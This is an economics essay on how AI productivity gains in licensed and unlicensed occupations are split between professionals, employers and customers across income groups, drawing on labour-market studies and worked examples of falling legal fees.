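The economists Makridis and Johnston used employment records that cover more than 95 percent of American employers from 2017 to 2024. They compared industries within the same state and year by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their workers' tasks AI can help with. By 2024, industries with exposure one standard deviation higher had about 10 percent higher output, 3.9 percent higher employment and a 4.8 percent higher wage bill.

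They calculate from this that workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar. Wages make up roughly 60 percent of output, so an industry that produces $100 pays about $60 in wages. If output grows by 10 percent, or $10, a 4.8 percent rise in wages adds $2.88, which is 29 percent of the extra output. At their usual 60 percent share, workers would have received $6.

The other 71 cents went to owners, who in licensed professions are often professionals themselves. The records cover wages but not the profits of partners and the self-employed, so if AI made a law partnership more profitable, the partners' extra income would count towards the 71 cents. About one American worker in five holds a licence, so the 29 cents is mostly an estimate for unlicensed work. It also doesn't measure what customers gained from lower prices.

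The timing also raises a doubt, because the effect begins in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to earlier business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code. But few workers had such tools in 2021, and the recovery from the pandemic helped some industries much more than others. Their method accounts for nationwide booms in an industry, but not for booms concentrated in certain states, such as one caused by software companies moving to Texas.

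Makridis and Johnston found that in states where workers rarely changed jobs before AI arrived, exposure to AI didn't raise employment, and wages rose less. They conclude that rules such as licensing stop workers from sharing in the gains by making it harder to move to better jobs. This is plausible, but they measured how often people changed jobs, which depends on many other things, such as housing costs and the mix of industries.

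Danish data show even less change in pay. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can help with and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots earned no more and worked no fewer hours than similar workers who didn't, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. This was true in every occupation, and even among daily users who reported large time savings. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks in the same job.

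At most four of the 11 occupations include much work that needs a licence or similar approval: legal professionals, accountants, teachers and financial advisers. Even in those groups many people don't need one. Denmark, for example, lets anyone sell legal advice and reserves mainly court work for licensed lawyers. Software developers, journalists, marketing staff and office clerks need no licence, and their pay didn't change either. Licensing therefore seems to have made little difference to the pay of salaried employees in the first two years of chatbots.

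The workers who did gain were chatbot users who changed occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did, but too few people switched to affect the average. They moved most often into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. Some of them might have done well without AI, but the pattern fits Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, in which AI helps people enter jobs that don't require a licence.

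### Writers, translators and human scribes

Freelancers set a new price for each job, so their income responds faster than a salary. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the online freelance marketplace Upwork in the months after ChatGPT's release. Writers and others whose work ChatGPT could do won about 2 percent fewer jobs a month than other freelancers, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5 percent. Highly rated freelancers were affected too, although a good reputation is the closest thing most of them have to a licence.

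Translators have been going through the same change for longer. Many translation agencies now run a text through software and hire a translator to correct it, commonly for 50 to 70 percent of the full rate per word. A hypothetical translator who charged 12 cents a word and translated 2,500 words a day earned $300. Correcting 5,000 words a day at 7 cents brings in $350. The client pays 42 percent less per word, and the translator earns $50 more per day, but only if there is twice as much text to correct. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond.

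In medicine, AI now drafts many of the notes that human scribes, who need no licence in most places, used to write. As the Wisconsin health system expanded its AI scribe, the number of practitioners with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. If that figure is annual, the saving is about $20,000 for each practitioner who gave up a human scribe, several times the price of the software. The health system kept most of the money, the doctors kept their jobs and felt less exhausted, and the scribes lost the work.

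AI could do nearly all of a scribe's job, and of much routine copywriting, but only a small part of a doctor's, which may explain the difference better than the licence does. Unlicensed employees have also kept their pay in jobs where AI does only part of the work, such as software development in the Danish study. Radiology is a licensed job that has kept growing even though AI now flags possible problems on many scans. American hospitals offered a record 1,451 training places for radiologists in 2025. The growing number of scans probably explains this better than the licence, though licensing does require the hospital to employ a radiologist for the final reading.

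A fairer test would compare people with the same skills and software, only some of whom need a licence. Translation comes close, because in countries such as Germany and Spain, courts and government offices often accept translations of birth certificates or contracts only from state-authorised translators, while anyone may translate a website. If fees for authorised translations stay high while ordinary fees fall, the difference would come from the authorisation and the cost of taking responsibility for errors, not from what AI can do.

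Prices also change at different speeds. A freelance writer's rate can fall within weeks, while law firms usually reset theirs once a year, audit contracts can run for several years and insurers negotiate doctors' fees in advance. Insurance delays price changes further in medicine because patients rarely see the price. Most of the medical and legal figures cover less than three years of use, and the Danish earnings data end in December 2024, before the current generation of AI could carry out long tasks on its own.

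## Income groups: who sells licensed services, who buys them and who goes without

When AI shortens legal work but a law firm keeps its fees steady, the gain usually goes to people who are already well paid. When fees fall, the gain goes to clients, rich and poor, and to some people who could not afford a lawyer before. How the gain is divided therefore affects the gap between income groups. The size of the effect depends on the occupation, because licensed workers include both lower-paid barbers and highly paid surgeons.

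### Licence holders from barbers to surgeons

Bae and colleagues used government wage survey data from 1983 to 2019 to study 22 occupations that every state licenses. These range from barbers and pest control workers to dentists, lawyers and physicians, and about two thirds of the workers in them are teachers or nurses. Licensed workers earned an average of $30.05 an hour in 2019 dollars, compared with $21.73 for everyone else. Much of that gap reflects education, since about two thirds of the licensed workers had a college degree, compared with a quarter of the others. Among workers with similar education, demographics and union membership, licensed workers earned about 8 percent more.

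Hair stylists are near the bottom of the pay scale. They average $12.50 an hour, and their training costs roughly $10,000, according to R Street. That is about 800 hours of pay. AI does little to speed up a haircut, so stylists have almost no productivity gain to keep or pass on to customers. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that AI saves the most time in high-paid occupations, including several of the best-paid licensed ones.

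In *The Earnings and Labor Supply of U.S. Physicians*, Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues linked the national registry of doctors to tax returns. The average physician earned $350,000 in 2017 and the median physician $265,000. Among physicians aged 40 to 55, 57 percent of surgeons were in the top 1 percent of households by income, compared with 16 percent of primary care doctors.

Doctors are also near the top of the income distribution in other rich countries. *International Comparison of Physician Incomes* (Buehler, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2026) compares tax records from four countries.

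| Country | Physicians in the top 10 percent of incomes | Physicians in the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 84% | 26% |
| Canada | 62% | 19% |
| Netherlands | 62% | 19% |
| Sweden | 60% | 5% |

*The American figures use household income and the others individual income, so they are not strictly comparable.*

American doctors earn more than twice as much on average as doctors in the other three countries. Their higher rank in the income distribution explains at most 22 percent of that difference, and the rest arises because high earners of all kinds make more in the United States. Most Swedish doctors are salaried public employees, so if AI saved them time, the public health service would probably get the financial gain. In the United States, more of the gain could go to doctors who own their practices.

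Business income makes up about a quarter of American physicians' earnings. This income would rise if practice owners kept the productivity gains from AI, but surveys miss much of it. Gottlieb and colleagues found that a large Census Bureau survey recorded incomes about $140,000 lower than tax returns did for doctors at the peak of their careers. Researchers who use such surveys to study professionals' pay could therefore overlook gains that went to owners.

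They also estimate that physicians personally receive about 25 cents of each extra dollar of revenue from changes in Medicare's rates. Doctors with AI scribes billed an extra $167 to $254 a month. If the same share applied to that money, each doctor would receive about $42 to $64 a month, and the rest would go to the practice's other costs, including the software.

Bakija, Cole and Heim (2012) used tax returns to identify the occupations of top earners. ABA Journal's *The One Percenters Include More Doctors than Lawyers* reports that in 2005 lawyers made up about 8 percent of the top 1 percent and medical occupations 15.7 percent. Executives and managers outside finance were the largest group, at 31 percent. The most typical business owners in the top 1 percent but below the top 0.1 percent are lawyers, physicians, dentists, consultants and specialised tradespeople, according to the Becker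 Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

### Why pay among licence holders spread out

Bae and colleagues found that the pay premium for licensed workers rose from about 5 percent in the 1980s to 8.5 percent in the 2010s. The best-paid group, which includes physicians, dentists, lawyers and pharmacists, gained the most. Their premium rose by about 10 percentage points by the early 1990s, and they kept most of that increase. Teachers, nurses and others in the middle group lost nearly all of their smaller early gains, while barbers, cosmetologists and others in the lowest group gained little.

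Pay among licensed workers therefore became more unequal. In 1983 a licensed worker at the 90th percentile earned about three times as much per hour as one at the 10th, and by 2019 about 4.6 times as much. This ratio rose less steeply among workers as a whole.

The economists attribute this to growing demand for highly skilled work, combined with strict entry rules that slowed the arrival of newcomers who would have held pay down. The supply of nurses and teachers grew faster, which probably held down their pay. AI could have a similar effect to that growth in demand, because it lets each professional sell more. If customers bought much more as prices fell, the professions with the strictest entry rules would again gain the most.

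The study can't show how much of the change licensing caused. All 22 occupations need a licence in every state, so there is no unlicensed group to compare them with, and growing demand for skills would have raised some of these wages anyway. After adjusting for education and other differences, the premium rose for the best-paid medical occupations but ended the period about where it began for lawyers and other well-paid professionals outside medicine. Lawyers also face strict entry rules, so such rules alone don't explain the rise in medicine. Public insurance probably contributes too, because it increases demand for doctors. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that this spending, combined with limits on entry, raises inequality at the top.

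A study by Chen, Franko and McGrath, cited by Bae and colleagues, found the opposite. From 2000 to 2016, low- and middle-income occupations earned a licence premium and high-income ones did not, and states where licensing laws covered more workers had less inequality. The studies may disagree partly because they count different occupations, since several of the highest-paid professions gained their licences long before the changes in law that such studies use.

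### What households spend on licensed services

When a price falls, richer households save more dollars because they spend more on almost everything, but the amount saved can be a larger share of a poorer household's income. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the fifth of households with the lowest incomes had an average pre-tax income of $18,125 in 2025 and spent an average of $37,935. The highest fifth had an average income of $286,188 and spent $159,512. Spending can exceed income because many retired people live on savings and other households borrow.

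The average household spent $170 on legal fees in 2022, according to Statista's *Average annual expenditure on legal fees per consumer unit*. Most households probably spent nothing that year and a few spent thousands on a divorce or a dispute over a will. Tax help is a more regular expense. The $220 that a preparer charged for a simple return in 2020 equals about 1.2 percent of the lowest fifth's average income and less than 0.1 percent of the highest fifth's.

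CareQuest Institute (2024), an oral health organisation, analysed a national survey of nearly half a million people from 2007 to 2021. Lower-income families also spent a larger share of their income on out-of-pocket dental care than richer families did, and the difference grew over time.

Spending on other medical care is harder to interpret because insurers and governments pay most of the bill. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the average household spent $1,260 on medical services and $4,310 on health insurance in 2025. In 2016, households in the lowest tenth of incomes paid $255 for medical services and those in the second-highest tenth paid $1,441, according to two series titled *Expenditures* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. That doesn't mean the poorest households received less than a fifth as much care, because Medicaid covers many of them at little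 or no charge.

Lower medical costs would therefore reach most people through premiums and taxes. Gottlieb and colleagues calculate that physicians' earnings made up 8.6 percent of American health spending in 2017, or $913 per person. If AI halved the time physicians spend on all care and the whole saving reached those who pay for that care, spending would fall by about 4 percent, or roughly $450 per person.

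Middle-income workers would notice a cut in health insurance premiums more than rich ones, because premiums depend little on salary. Lower Medicaid costs would help taxpayers, but Medicaid patients would gain only if the government used the savings to improve their care. Being able to get an appointment matters more to these patients than the price.

Large cuts in doctors' pay could also make appointments harder to get. Reducing American doctors' average income by 75 percent, to the Swedish level, would save 6 percent of health spending, according to Buehler and colleagues, who warn that this could change who becomes a doctor. But if AI halved the time needed for each service, doctors could charge less per service and still earn as much per year by seeing more patients.

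### People who go without

The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for civil legal aid, surveyed low-income Americans for its 2022 *Justice Gap* report. About three quarters of low-income households had faced at least one civil legal problem in the past year, such as one involving debt, benefits or housing. They received no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of the problems that substantially affected them.

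Lower fees might bring in fewer clients than the 92 percent figure suggests, because respondents judged for themselves whether they had received enough help, some problems don't need a lawyer, and many people don't realise that their problem is a legal one. But cost was a common reason for not looking for help. About a fifth of American adults said in the Federal Reserve's 2022 household survey that they had skipped dental care in the past year because they couldn't afford it.

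Someone who already goes without a lawyer gains nothing when lawyers earn more, except indirectly through the taxes lawyers pay. A modest fall in fees may not help either. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's $800 deposit, and a lawyer who is certain to recover it charges $1,000. The tenant would lose $200 by hiring the lawyer. The table shows how this changes as the fee falls, including the cuts of 29 and 50 percent from the earlier model of a profession whose members work twice as fast.

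| What the tenant does | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hires a lawyer at the old fee | $1,000 | −$200 |
| Hires a lawyer after a 29 percent cut | $710 | $90 |
| Hires a lawyer after a 50 percent cut | $500 | $300 |
| Sends a letter written with $20 software, which always works | $20 | $780 |
| Sends the same letter, which works half the time | $20 | $380 on average |

The software is better for the tenant than a half-price lawyer even if its letter works only half the time. It also requires less money upfront, which matters to a household in the lowest income fifth, where $500 is more than a week's income. The calculation leaves out the risk that the letter makes things worse, for example by admitting that the tenant owes rent.

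This argument is strongest for services that consist of information and documents. AI can't fill a tooth, so someone who can't afford a dentist needs a cheaper practitioner or a free appointment. AI could still help if it freed dentists' time for patients with public insurance, as giving hygienists wider duties did.

### Who asks a chatbot instead

In early 2025, people who could already afford a professional were more likely to use ChatGPT, a free substitute, than those most likely to go without. The Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults with a college degree had used it, compared with 18 percent of those with a high school education or less. Pew counted any use, not just legal or medical questions, and education is only a rough guide to income. The gap may also have narrowed since then as more people started using chatbots.

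Many people use chatbots for health information. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, about one adult in six did so at least monthly. In OpenAI's own survey, reported in January 2026, three in five American adults said they had used AI for their health or health care in the previous three months. Part of the difference comes from the wording and from two years of growth in use, and OpenAI also has an interest in a high number.

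More than half of the users in OpenAI's survey had checked symptoms, and almost half had asked what a medical term or instruction meant. Some of these answers replace a doctor's visit, and others help a patient prepare for one or lead them to book one. OpenAI also reported that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours, when the alternative is often to wait or go to an emergency department.

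Doctors lose a fee when an insured person skips a visit because a chatbot answered their question. But they lose no income when the person is uninsured and would not have seen a doctor anyway, and they may gain a patient if the chatbot warns that a symptom is serious.

### A worked example with legal fees

Lower fees would spread a productivity gain across income groups far more evenly than higher professional incomes would. The example below applies the 29 and 50 percent cuts to household spending on lawyers. The 29 percent cut assumes a fixed number of lawyers and a demand elasticity of 2, while the 50 percent cut assumes open entry. It rests on five assumptions:

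- The average household still spends $170 a year on lawyers, as in 2022.
- Each income group spends the same share of its total budget on lawyers.
- Each group buys twice as much legal help after the cut, which adds one new purchase for each existing one.
- A new purchase is worth half the fee cut to the buyer on average, because some buyers would have paid almost the old fee and others would pay only the new one.
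- If lawyers keep the gain as income, 90 percent of it goes to households in the highest fifth and 10 percent to the fourth. Lawyers' households are probably not quite this concentrated.

| Income group | Legal spending now | Gain if fees fall 29% | Gain if fees fall 50% | The same total as in the 50% column, kept by lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $79 | $34 | $59 | $0 |
| Second fifth | $107 | $46 | $80 | $0 |
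| Middle fifth | $143 | $62 | $107 | $0 |
| Fourth fifth | $191 | $83 | $143 | $64 |
| Highest fifth | $331 | $144 | $248 | $574 |

*Dollars per household per year, averaged over all households in the group.*

If legal fees fall by half, the highest-income fifth of households saves the most, $248, because it buys the most legal help. That is less than 0.1 percent of its average income, while the lowest fifth's $59 is about 0.3 percent. If lawyers keep the total savings instead, the highest fifth gets $574 and the lowest three fifths get nothing.

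The 29 percent column leaves out lawyers' gain, which in the earlier model is about as large as their clients'. With that gain included, the highest fifth would gain about $460 per household and the lowest fifth still only $34. Open entry would give the lowest fifth at least $59. It would give them more if demand were as elastic as in the 29 percent case, because people would then buy four times as much legal help instead of twice as much.

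The assumption about budgets matters most for the poorest households. If they spend half as much on lawyers as assumed, their gain is half as large. The assumption about new clients could be wrong in either direction, because poorer people have more unmet legal needs but less money to pay even the lower fee. The example also leaves out businesses, which buy a large share of legal work. Their savings could reach households through lower prices or higher wages, or go to shareholders, who are mostly well off.

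Even for the lowest fifth, $59 a year is a small amount. It is also an average. Most households gain nothing, while the tenant with the deposit gains several hundred dollars. The amount people would pay for legal help also understates its value when they have little money. A tenant facing eviction may be able to pay only $100 for help that keeps the family housed.

### Could poorer people end up with worse service?

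Cheap AI services could create a two-tier system, with human professionals for people who can pay and unsupervised software for everyone else. A wealthy client can ask a lawyer to check what the chatbot wrote and sue the lawyer over a mistake, while a poor client may not notice the mistake until a court date has passed. The harm can be as serious as death, as in the cases that led to therapy chatbot laws.

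The strength of this objection depends on what help the person would otherwise have had. For someone who would have had no lawyer, a letter that works half the time is an improvement if it rarely does harm. But replacing a legal aid lawyer or a Medicaid doctor with software could leave the people who now rely on them worse off. Governments would be tempted to do so because they would save money while patients and clients bore the risk. A law could allow cheap AI services and still protect existing access to human help.

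A ban on the cheap service leaves poorer people with the choices they had before, unless the state also pays for more lawyers or therapists. Requiring a licence holder's approval is a compromise. Many uninsured people could pay the $27 that an approved assessment cost in the earlier therapy example, but some could not.

### Licences that support middle incomes

Some licences help people without a four-year degree earn a middle income. R Street, which generally favours fewer licences, lists median pay of $62,350 a year for electricians, $62,340 for licensed practical nurses and $94,260 for dental hygienists. Training and skill also account for part of this pay, but ending these licences could still lower the pay of people who earn far less than surgeons.

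Licences may also help groups that employers tend to underpay. Bae and colleagues found a licence premium of about 13 percent for women and 1 percent for men. They cite research by Blair and Chung that put it at 16 percent for Black men, more than for white men. Blair and Chung suggest that employers take a licence as a sign that the holder probably has no criminal record, because many states refuse licences to people who have one. Those refusals shut out people with a record, who are often poor, so part of the gain for Black men without a record comes at the expense of Black men with one.

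The requirements are also hardest on people with little money. Research cited by R Street found that a licence discourages people from entering an occupation about twice as much when it takes a month or more to earn. Makridis and McLaughlin found that most of the restrictions states added from 2017 to 2022 were in occupations with lower hourly pay. Those rules raise the pay of workers who get in, but keep out others who may earn even less.

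States don't need to treat all these licences alike. Letting software companies sell legal documents or routine prescription renewals would put pressure mainly on lawyers' and doctors' incomes. Electricians would lose little, because they do most of their work by hand, and they would pay less for a will. Nurses are in between, because AI can shorten much of their paperwork. Hospitals usually decide whether the time saved goes to patients, shorter shifts or smaller staffs.
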